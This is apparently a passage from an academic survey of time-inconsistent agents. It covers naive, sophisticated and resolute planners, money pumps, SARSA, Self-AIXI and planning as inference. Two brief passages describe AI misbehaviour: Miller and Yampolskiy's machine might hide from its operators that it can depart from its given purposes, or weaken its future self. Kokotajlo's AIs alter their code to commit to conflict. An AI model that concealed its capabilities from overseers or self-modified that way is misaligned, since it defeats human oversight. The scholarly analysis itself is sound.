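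White notes that the constraint would have no effect if every reason came from a single value. A program that maximises one reward number has only one value. It has no separate category for reasons that the best plan has already outweighed, so it will reason like Pierre whenever doing so would yield more reward.

### Sophisticated planning

Economists apply the prediction view to people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the agent discounts the future. A person who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

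The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate their later choices. The naive agent keeps counting each delay from today, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero at every simulated step.

In their example, an agent walks through a small town to find a place to eat. It would most like to reach the Vegetarian Cafe, but the shortest route passes a Donut Store. There is a longer route that avoids this store, and another Donut Store closer to the start. Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 and the cafe is worth 24. Seen from the start, the options are:

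| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe, by the short route | 6 | 24/7 ≈ 3.4 |
| Cafe, by the long route | 7 | 24/8 = 3 |
| Nearer Donut Store | 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Donut Store on the short route | 4 | 10/5 = 2 |

The naive agent takes the short route to the cafe. When it reaches the Donut Store, donuts are worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 24/3 = 8, so it goes in for donuts, which was the worst outcome in the table. The sophisticated agent knows this would happen, so it values the short route at 2 and takes the long one. If there were no long route, it would go straight to the nearer Donut Store. If the cafe were worth more than 30, it would correctly predict that it could resist the donuts and would take the short route.

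Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, worked out how much this foresight can save. Their agent tries to complete a task at the lowest total cost, but it multiplies any immediate cost by b. Suppose b is 2, and a job costs 1 today, with the cost multiplied by 1.9 each day until a deadline in ten days. The naive agent sees a cost of 2 for doing the job today and 1.9 for doing it tomorrow, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every day and does the job on day 10, at a cost of 613.

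The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. On day 9 it would wait, for the same reason. On day 8 it would know that waiting meant doing the job on day 10, when the cost is 3.61 times as high, so it would do the job at once. On day 7 it would wait for day 8. This alternation continues back to today, when the agent does the job at a cost of 1. If the deadline were one day later, it would wait until tomorrow and do the job at a cost of 1.9.

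Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible. The proof also works backwards, assuming at each point that the limit holds at every later point. The agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost path. That step would seem to cost b times its true cost, and the agent's later selves would incur at most b times the lowest remaining cost, so this option seems to cost at most b times the lowest total. The agent chooses another option only if it seems to cost no more, and the true cost is never higher than it seems, so the limit holds at this point too.

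A naive agent has no such protection, and its cost can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Knowing about the bias but underestimating it can be just as bad. If an agent overestimates its bias factor as b′, its cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible. An agent that is unsure how biased it is is therefore safer overestimating the bias than underestimating it, though most people apparently underestimate theirs.

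### How foresight can make things worse

These guarantees apply to costs. With rewards, the results are reversed. Suppose the agent can collect a prize once, the prize is worth 1 today and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day until day 10, and b is still 2. The naive agent plans to wait for day 10, but on day 9 it values taking the prize more than waiting one more day, so it collects 323. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the prize on day 9. On day 8 it would therefore compare 2 times the prize's current value for taking it with 1.9 times for waiting until day 9, and take it. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so it takes the prize now.

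| | Best possible | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job whose cost grows each day | 1 | 613 | 1 |
| Prize whose value grows each day | 613 | 323 | 1 |

A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent can end up with an exponentially small share. This can happen even though the sophisticated agent's forecasts are correct every day, because each day it still favours the present and rightly distrusts what it will do the next day.

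Foresight can also do harm in problems with costs, within the limit of b. Suppose b is 2, so the agent counts present costs double, and it has two routes. The first costs 100 now and 1 later, but the agent will put off the later payment and end up paying 1.9 instead. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent doesn't foresee the delay, so it values the first route's cost at 201, takes that route and actually pays 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay and values the first route's cost at 201.9, so it chooses the second and pays 201.8. Present bias made the two routes look almost equal, so correctly predicting the extra 0.9 was enough to make the sophisticated agent choose the much more expensive one.

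Offering a sophisticated agent more money can even make it refuse a job. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a task whose first stage costs 3. The agent can then finish immediately for 3 more, or put off the end for free and pay 5. With b at 2, it behaves as follows:

- **A reward of 9:** The agent knows that if it put off the end, the last payment would feel like 10 and it would give up. It would therefore finish on time. From the start the task looks like 6 + 3 = 9, so it begins.
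- **A reward of 10:** The last payment is now just worth making, so the agent would put it off. From the start the task looks like 6 + 5 = 11, so it refuses.
- **A reward of 11:** The agent accepts, puts off the end and pays 8 in total.

An agent that can foresee these problems can try to change its options in advance. In the prize example, removing the option to collect on day 9 is enough. The day 8 self would then choose between taking 170 at once and waiting for 613, so it would wait, and so would every earlier self. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that removing the right small fraction of the options can always turn an exponential loss into a much smaller, polynomial one.

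### SARSA and the cliff

Reinforcement learning has a simple version of the prediction view in SARSA. Its name lists the five things it uses for each update: a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The update differs from Q-learning only in using the value of the action the program actually takes next, instead of the highest value among the actions available. If the program sometimes makes mistakes, its estimates for earlier steps therefore come to reflect the reward those mistakes lose.

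Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning shows the effect with a task called cliff walking. The program starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the program back to the start. The program makes a random move one time in ten.

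Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. SARSA learns to go up to the top of the grid, across and down again, which takes 17 steps. On the edge path, the program takes ten steps directly above the cliff, each with a 2.5% chance of a random move downwards, so it has about a 22% chance of falling on each crossing. During training, SARSA scores about −25 per attempt and Q-learning about −50, even though Q-learning's path would be better for a program that makes no random moves.

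Which program is right depends on whether the slips will continue. If the random moves gradually stop, both programs end up on the short path. SARSA's safer path makes sense for a robot that will always have an unreliable motor. For a program that will stop exploring before anyone uses it, the long path wastes four steps, unless SARSA can learn that the slips have stopped.

### Self-AIXI

SARSA learns how its own behaviour affects its reward without having an explicit model of itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical agent that does have one. The agent is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, updates their probabilities as it observes more, and searches through all its possible future actions for the best plan. No real machine could do the computation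 this requires, so researchers use AIXI as a standard of comparison.

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. The new agent, Self-AIXI, has the same beliefs about its environment, but it also has beliefs about which policy it is following, and it updates these by observing its own actions. The two agents choose as follows:

AIXI: the action a with the highest Q∗(h, a)

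Self-AIXI: the action a with the highest Qᶻ(h, a)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and both values are averages over the environments the agent considers possible. Q∗ is calculated using the best later actions, while Qᶻ is calculated using the later actions the agent predicts it will take. Self-AIXI therefore maximises only over the present action.

An agent that predicts its future actions and chooses only the present one can still improve. The action it chooses is at least as good as the one it had predicted it would take. It then updates its self-prediction on this action, so its next calculation assumes slightly better behaviour later on, which can reveal a further improvement. MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games, similarly trains a network to predict the moves that its search recommends.

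Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero over time, under three main conditions:

- The true environment must be among those the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers. This is difficult to arrange, because its policy depends on a calculation over all of them. They left open which useful sets of policies qualify.
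- The agent must be "sensible off-policy". On average, its later losses after the worst action it could take now must not be much larger than its losses after the action it does take. They expect this to hold except in unusual cases, but did not prove it.

The third condition matters because an agent could predict itself well on the path it follows but badly on paths it avoids. In the review example, an agent that thinks it has an even chance of writing the review if it accepts values accepting at 2.5, so it declines and never learns that it would have written the review.

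The proof also limits how much small errors can add up to. If changing only the present action could never improve the expected result by more than β, the total shortfall is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), where α is the allowance in the third condition. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.05, the limit is about 18β. This limit rises with γ, so the guarantee is weaker for agents that give more weight to the distant future.

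Catt and colleagues also compared simplified versions that a computer can run. The self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in two. Because the agent's goals stay the same in both the theory and these tests, its forecast gets closer to the behavior assumed under the choice view as it learns more about itself.

### Agents that simulate their own program

Some agents don't have to learn how they behave, because they can read it from their own program. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans that a developer wrote for reaching those goals. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents one that runs its own program forward in a model of the environment before it acts. Its program determines which action it would prefer in each state, so in a predictable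 environment it has only one future to simulate, while an ordinary planner has to consider a branching tree of possible actions.

If the simulation shows that the agent would go round in circles, miss a deadline or enter a forbidden state, the agent can drop the goal before spending any effort on it, just as the professor declines the review. It can also look for a detour by searching through the other actions its program allows until it finds a state from which its usual behaviour would reach the goal. It then changes its next few steps and relies on a prediction of its usual behaviour for the rest.

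Hübner and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent's program always moved it to the free square nearest its destination. When a wall was in the way, the original agent moved back and forth forever. An agent that looked for a detour near its starting point reached the destination in 15 moves after examining 8,414 states. One that followed its usual behaviour for as long as possible needed 19 moves but examined only 2,578 states.

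The method worked less well when walls appeared and disappeared at random. In one test, the planning agent used only forecasts that it was at least 90% sure of. When a wall changed about once every ten steps, the agent got across in time in only 30% of runs, mostly because it spent too long searching. An agent that picked a random action whenever its preferred one looked bad always got across, though by a much longer path. Once walls changed more than about four times in ten steps, the random agent's paths were about as short as the planning agent's, and the random agent did no searching. In all these tests, the planning agent knew its own program perfectly but could not predict the walls.

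## Settling the whole plan in advance and keeping to it

On the commitment view, an agent tries to prevent its own lapses by settling its policy at the start and keeping to it. A sophisticated agent can foresee its lapses but can only plan around them.

An agent can keep to its plan by limiting its later options or changing what it will later want. It can also do neither and keep to the plan simply because it adopted it, which philosophers call resolute choice.

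### Limiting later options

The ropes hold Ulysses whatever he wants by then, but milder devices only make giving in less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who means to save for retirement but each time prefers one more small indulgence. She could join a scheme at work that deposits part of her pay automatically, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Leaving the scheme today would then give her nothing extra to spend today. If her employer has no such scheme, she could promise a friend that she will save, which works if she hates breaking promises.

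A person who uses these devices still does whatever she prefers at the time among the options she has left, so an agent on the prediction view can use them too. In fact, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) point out in *Doing It Now or Later* that only sophisticated people want them.

### Changing later preferences

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats then have no effect on him, and the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

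A machine might be able to change itself more precisely, by rewriting the part of its program that ranks outcomes. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) analyses a machine that gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. It prefers the 30 on Monday, but on Tuesday it will prefer the 16. To prevent this, it can change the weight on Monday to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change.

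| When it compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday, without the change | 16 | 30/2 = 15 |
| Tuesday, if it made the change on Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |

As each day passes, t falls by one and m rises by one, so each date keeps the weight it had on Monday. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that advanced AIs would try to preserve their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. But this machine has to rewrite its utility function to preserve Monday's priorities.

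Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why a machine might not do this, at least at first. Its designers may have blocked such changes. It may dislike changing itself, or find that the change would set back another goal. It may have an easier way to control its future self, such as making that self less intelligent or less informed so that it defers to the old plan. It may want to hide from its operators that it can depart from the purposes they gave it. It may be in a hurry to gather resources before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Finally, the new formula uses elapsed time, which under relativity depends on how fast the machine travels.

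The last two reasons apply only to a machine with goals on a cosmic scale, but the first could apply to any system with an access control. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose time-consistent preferences from the start. Standard reinforcement learning already has such preferences because it uses a constant discount factor.

### Plans and resolutions

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, most fully in a 1990 book. A resolute agent has no physical restraints or penalties to hold it to its plan, and it may still want to do something else.

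Michael Bratman holds that plans settle some questions in advance, which explains why anyone would keep to them. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday can book a hotel and turn down other invitations, so the plan helps her coordinate with other people and with her own later actions. This only works if she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go, so Bratman thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

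The philosopher John Broome's version of the story of Abraham shows how keeping to a plan helps. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain, and he can also reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But setting out and turning back is worse than staying at home, because it damages Isaac's trust in him. If Abraham treats his first decision as settled, he avoids this result without acting against a preference.

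Temptation is harder, because the person now prefers to drop the plan. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that sends an electric current through his body. Each week he can move up one setting and is paid $10,000 if he does, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, yet the highest settings are agony. Bratman adds that a planner normally shouldn't abandon a plan if, at the end of it, she would regret having done so. A man who planned to stop at a low setting should therefore stop there. In later work, Bratman suggests that the man is under rational pressure to change his preference, so that he doesn't have to act against it.

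Richard Holton's account of resolutions deals with temptation more directly. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. Temptation often affects judgement as well as desire. For example, a smoker who resolved in the morning to quit may sincerely think by evening that one cigarette would do no harm. If she reconsiders then, she will probably decide to smoke. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider, and that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. On his account, if she doesn't reconsider, she never forms a new judgement about whether to smoke, so she doesn't have to act against one.

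### Three agents and a money pump

The usual argument for resolute choice involves a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent paying for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 about a professor and a dean with three contracts:

- a full professorship at $5,000
- an associate professorship at $5,500
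- an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor prefers being a full professor to being an associate, and being an associate to being an assistant, because in both cases the higher rank outweighs an extra $500. But he prefers being an assistant to being a full professor, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

In a simple version of the money pump, the professor starts with the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and finally the associate post for the full professorship in return for a $20 bribe. If the professor considers each trade in isolation, he accepts all three and ends up with his original post and $20 less.

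A naive planner considers all the outcomes before starting but may still fall into the trap. He could reasonably aim for the associate post, make the first two trades, and then pay for the third because he prefers the full professorship. A sophisticated planner foresees that he would make the third trade, so he takes the assistant post, stops there, and pays the dean nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works against foresight by asking for the money first. The dean now makes these offers to the full professor, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

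1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate post.
3. Take the assistant post.

If the professor is a sophisticated planner, he works backwards from the third offer. He would take the assistant post there, so at the second offer he is choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. He pays the $20, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

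A naive planner refuses the first offer, because keeping the contract for free is better than paying for it. He then ends up with one of the other posts. A resolute planner can plan to refuse every offer and keep to that plan.

| Planner | Bribe comes last | Bribe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | may end with full professorship, minus $20 | associate or assistant post |
| Sophisticated | assistant post | full professorship, minus $20 |
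| Resolute, plans to refuse every trade | full professorship | full professorship |

Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can lead a sophisticated agent with circular preferences to pay more than $1,000,000, provided that small gains of money don't change those preferences.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an older pump that also works against sophisticated agents, but only if the exploiter keeps repeating offers that the agent has refused. It also requires the strong assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. The newer pump avoids this assumption because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

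### Is it irrational to keep the plan?

The resolute professor pays nothing, but at the third offer he turns down a post he prefers to the one he has. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because if the professor's preferences already include everything he cares about, he has no reason to refuse.

David Gauthier, another defender of resolute choice, replies that the professor does better by following the plan than he would have without it. Without the plan, he would have paid $20. But as Bratman has argued, this reason no longer applies when the third offer arrives, because the professor can't go back to never having made a plan. He can only choose between two contracts, and he prefers the one his plan rules out.

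Gauthier and McClennen therefore defend the agent's method of deciding rather than the single act. They hold that an act is rational if it comes from the method that serves the agent best overall, and a method that includes keeping good plans often does better than one that always recalculates. *Resolution and Resolve* also questions whether a person's preferences at each moment settle what is rational for her at that moment, which it describes as an assumption philosophers have taken too uncritically from economics.

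Perhaps the professor cares about keeping his plans. Then he prefers "full professorship, plan kept" to "assistant post, plan broken", and he never acts against his preferences. Gustafsson asks why he would care, since he adopted the plan to avoid paying, and by the third offer no one can make him pay any more. Sticking to the plan for its own sake is then like honouring a sunk cost. If the professor instead drops his circular preferences when he adopts the plan, he escapes the pump but concedes that those preferences were the problem.

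Gustafsson's objection is strong in this example, because the professor's trouble comes from his strange preferences. It is weaker for the self-torturer, who would end up in agony if he followed his preference every week. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that even he may not need resoluteness. Someone who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but she doesn't need to choose the minute in advance. She only has to pass up what she would most enjoy often enough to get it done.

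A designer who only wants good results may not care whether philosophers call the agent irrational. A program that computes a policy once and then looks up each action never recalculates, so it is resolute without needing willpower. Its results depend on how good the policy was when the program computed it.

### When to stop

In a stopping problem, the agent only has to decide when to take a single action. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* defines the three planners formally. Let Vₜ(plan) be the value of a plan by the agent's standards at time t.

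- **Precommitted:** find the plan with the highest V₀ and follow it to the end.
- **Naive:** at each time t, find the plan with the highest Vₜ and take only its first step.
- **Sophisticated:** at each time t, choose the step with the highest Vₜ, given what the agent will actually do later.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person has a coupon for one film, which she can use on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in the order they are shown. She gives any future enjoyment half the weight of present enjoyment.

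If she can precommit on the first Saturday, she compares 3 now with half of 13, or 6.5, and commits to the last film. If she can't precommit and is naive, she makes the same plan, but on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 6.5 and uses the coupon then. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and uses the coupon on the first Saturday, for the worst film, just as the sophisticated agent took the growing prize at once.

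*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* describes how a naive agent could become sophisticated by repeating a problem and planning around what it did last time. In the film example, each repetition leaves her worse off. After seeing the film worth 8, she expects to give in on the third Saturday again, so she takes the film worth 5 on the second Saturday. In the next round she expects to take that film again, so she takes the one worth 3 instead.

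Precommitment has less effect when the sacrifice is immediate. Suppose she has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film.

| Planner | Film she sees with the coupon | Film she misses for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted on the first Saturday | 13 | 5 |
| Naive | 8 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | 3 | 5 |
| No present bias | 13 | 3 |

In the report example, precommitting on the first Saturday leaves her no better off than foresight does. She commits to the second Saturday because missing a film worth 3 today feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which she values at only 2.5 now. Precommitment protects a plan from later biases but preserves any bias she had when she made it. If she had committed a week earlier, when all four Saturdays were still in the future, she would have chosen to miss the film worth 3.

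### How precommitment fails

Sometimes no binding device exists. The filmgoer could bind herself by buying an advance ticket for the last film, but the cinema may not sell them. On the first Saturday she would give up as much as 3.5 units of that day's enjoyment for a ticket, the difference between 6.5 and 3. A device that required her to give up more would be of no use to her.

The chance to commit can also come too late. Miller and Yampolskiy's machine accepts a free way to lock in the 30 if the offer comes on Monday, but refuses it on Tuesday because by then it prefers the 16. Similarly, once people have built houses on the flood plain, a government gains nothing by promising not to build levees. Supporters of updateless decision theory want agents to act as they would have committed to act beforehand, even if they never had the chance to commit.

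A commitment can be sensible when the agent makes it and bad once the agent learns more. Suppose the retirement saver locks away $5,000 and then needs $3,000 to repair her roof. She has to borrow at 20% interest while her own money earns 4%, which costs her $480 a year. A better contract would have made an exception for emergencies, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Miller and Yampolskiy likewise point out that a machine can't keep its future self obedient by weakening it if that future self will face too many situations for the machine to give instructions for each one.

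Resolute agents can avoid this by dropping a plan when they learn something it didn't allow for. But then they have to tell new information from excuses, and people are bad at that when they're tempted. For example, a smoker who decides that one cigarette is harmless may think she has learned something new.

Some commitments fail because the agent can't form the intention to carry them out. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention. If you pass, the money is in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

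Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. Intending to drink and then drinking would leave you $990,000 better off, so the deal looks excellent. But when the afternoon comes, your choice is this:

| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| The money arrived | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| It didn't arrive | −$10,000 | $0 |

Not drinking is better by $10,000 in both cases. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and therefore you don't really intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, and the million dollars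 gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to actually do it.

Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person can adopt the plan, collect the million dollars and then drink the toxin, because she did well to adopt the plan. Many philosophers find this absurd. Bratman's test of regret implies that she shouldn't drink, since she will have nothing to regret that evening if she keeps the money and skips the toxin. A planner who follows this test can therefore resist temptation but probably can't win the money.

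Finally, two parties can each commit in order to influence the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, and each driver loses 10 points in a crash. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, and if they both do it at once, they crash.

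Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*, and argued that advanced AIs could get into one. In his example, two AIs each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to go to war. Both would have done better to think for longer first, but each had a reason to commit before it learned what the other had done.

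Kokotajlo thinks this could be worse for AIs than for people, because an AI may be able to make a drastic commitment by changing its code, though he is not certain that the problem is serious. He once resolved to follow an updateless theory, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself to it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid such races, but its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

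## Planning as inference: later actions as unknowns to be inferred

Statisticians assign a probability to an unknown and update it on evidence. Planning as inference treats an agent's future actions the same way, computing which are probable assuming things go well. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that the unknowns include the agent's future observations as well as its future actions.

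The main attraction is practical, because researchers who set planning up this way can use the many existing methods for approximate inference, as Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. But a calculation that treats both the agent's actions and chance events as unknowns can fail to account for the fact that the agent can choose only its actions.

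### Supposing that things go well

Hagai Attias introduced planning as inference in 2003, and Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey extended it in 2006. According to Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, Attias looked for the single most probable course of events, while Toussaint and Storkey repeatedly adjusted a policy to make success more likely. Levine's 2018 tutorial gives the version that most researchers now cite. It has four steps:

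1. Give each action a prior probability, which is its probability before considering whether it is any good.
2. Add a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to each time step, with a probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward), the number e ≈ 2.72 raised to the power of the reward.
3. Suppose that every one of these variables is "yes".
4. Use the rules of probability to compute how likely each action is, given that supposition.

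The probability of a whole course of events, given success, is then proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by exp(total reward). If nothing depends on chance and all actions start out equally likely, the course with the highest reward is the most probable, and each unit of reward lost divides a course's probability by about 2.72.

If a reward is above 0, exp(reward) is greater than 1 and can't be a probability. Levine notes that subtracting the highest possible reward from every outcome's reward solves this without changing how the outcomes compare. The rewards in the review example would then be 0, −6 and −15 instead of 10, 4 and −5. This section uses the original numbers because they lead to the same choices.

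Suppose the professor's prior probability of writing the review, once she has accepted it, is 0.1. The calculation starts at the last step, like backward induction, and averages exp(reward) over what she might do there:

Accept: 0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^−5 ≈ 2,202.65

Decline: e^4 ≈ 54.60

Taking logarithms converts these figures back to the scale of the rewards. Accepting is worth ln 2,202.65, or about 7.70, which is more than the 4 for declining. If accepting and declining were equally likely beforehand, the professor now accepts with probability 97.6%. On the prediction view, accepting was worth −3.5 with the same probability of 0.1.

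The gap arises because exponentials make large rewards count for far more than small ones, so the 0.9 chance of stalling adds almost nothing to the total. Conditioning on success lowers the probability that she stalls after accepting from 0.9 to about 1 in 360,000. Levine calls this kind of average a soft maximum because it is close to the value of the best option when the rewards are large. In this example, accepting beats declining as long as the prior probability of writing is above about 1 in 400, whereas on the prediction view it has to be above 0.6.

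### Confusing choice with luck

Now suppose that the professor always writes her reviews, but the journal's server loses nine out of ten, and a lost review has the same result as stalling. Accepting is now a gamble, again with an expected value of −3.5, and she can do nothing to improve the odds.

Plain conditioning on success also gives this gamble a value of 7.70, because the calculation uses the same numbers. The professor turns down a certain 4 for a gamble she will probably lose, because she has in effect assumed that things will go well and inferred that the server will work.

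Researchers call this error optimistic inference. Levine describes the agent as assuming that it has some control over how the world responds to its actions, so it may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a very high reward. The error disappears if the world is deterministic, because each action then has only one possible result, and assuming success can't change that result.

Levine's repair uses variational inference, a method that approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. The person using the method decides which parts of the simpler distribution may vary. Levine holds the world's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of its responses to each action, at their true values and lets only the agent's policy change. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a cost for departing from its prior. If q is the new probability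 of writing, accepting is worth the highest value of:

10q − 5(1 − q) − [q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9)]

The penalty in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q stays at 0.1 and rises to ln 10, about 2.30, when q is 1.

In the server case, q is the chance that the review survives, so it is fixed at 0.1. Accepting is worth −3.5, and the professor correctly declines. But when the 0.1 describes her own later behaviour, she can change q. Moving it almost to 1 brings a reward of 10 minus a penalty of about 2.30, so accepting is still worth 7.70. The repair removes the agent's optimism about luck but doesn't change how it views itself.

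The planner can also take the prediction view by holding the later policy at its prior. Then q stays at 0.1 in both cases, and accepting is worth −3.5.

| Method | Server loses 9 reviews in 10 | Professor stalls 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning on success | 7.70 | 7.70 |
| World's dynamics held fixed | −3.5 | 7.70 |
| World's dynamics and later policy held fixed | −3.5 | −3.5 |

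Which of the last two rows is right for the professor depends on what the 0.1 means. The prior in Levine's tutorial gives every action the same probability and is not a forecast. Anyone who wants a different prior can include it in the rewards, for example by cutting the reward for writing from 10 to 7.70. If the 0.1 reflects a habit that the professor can overcome with some effort, a value a little below 10 is reasonable. If it is a good forecast of what she will do even after this planning, raising q is as much wishful thinking as expecting the server to work. The last row also suits a program that learned its prior from poor players' games and will go on playing like them, since it should expect to play poorly.

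Even for a habit, the cost of 2.30 is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the units of reward. Levine includes an adjustable "temperature" α, which replaces exp(reward) with exp(reward/α). This multiplies the cost of departing from the prior by α. For the professor who stalls nine times in ten, with the world's dynamics held fixed, the value of accepting changes as follows:

| α | Value of accepting |
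|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.70 |
| 10 | −2.01 |
| very large | −3.5 |

At a very low temperature, the professor faces almost no penalty for changing her behaviour, so she plans as she would on the choice view. At a very high temperature, the penalty outweighs any benefit of changing, so she plans as she would on the prediction view. She switches from accepting to declining when α rises past about 2.6. An ordinary expected-value calculation has no such switch, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number never changes which option is best.

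With a uniform prior, Levine's repaired method is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for getting good results, and the variety helps the agent explore. The agent therefore sometimes takes actions it rates below the best.

### Which kind of inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that researchers used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. They compared these with what they call planning inference, which finds the best policy:

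- **Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference** finds the single most probable combination of actions and events.
- **Marginal MAP inference** finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over events.
- **Marginal inference** sums over all actions and events, as in the professor's 7.70.
- **Planning inference** finds the best policy, averaging over events.

All four can be written as variational problems that differ only in how they weight entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In planning inference, the entropy of the world's responses counts and the entropy of the agent's actions doesn't. There is no prior over actions to depart from, so the method simply takes the maximum over policies:

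Value = (1/λ) max ln E[exp(λ × total reward)]

Here λ is a positive number that sets how willing the agent is to take risks. As in the choice view, the best policy for the professor who would stall is to accept and write, and its value is 10 for any λ.

For the professor with the faulty server, accepting is worth 7.70 if λ is 1, −2.01 if λ is 0.1, and −3.5 in the limit as λ approaches 0. So although planning inference treats the agent's actions as choices, it still overvalues lucky outcomes unless λ is close to 0 or the planner also holds the world's dynamics fixed.

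The other common error is to plan a fixed sequence of actions, which makes an agent underestimate how well it can do. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent controls a knob and has to finish at a goal location. With the knob at its maximum, the agent can jump to the goal from any other location, but the jump it needs depends on where it is. If it is already at the goal, its next action moves it to a random other location. With the knob at zero, any jump from another location leads to the goal. Finishing at the goal is worth 1 with the knob at its maximum and 0.33 with the knob lower.

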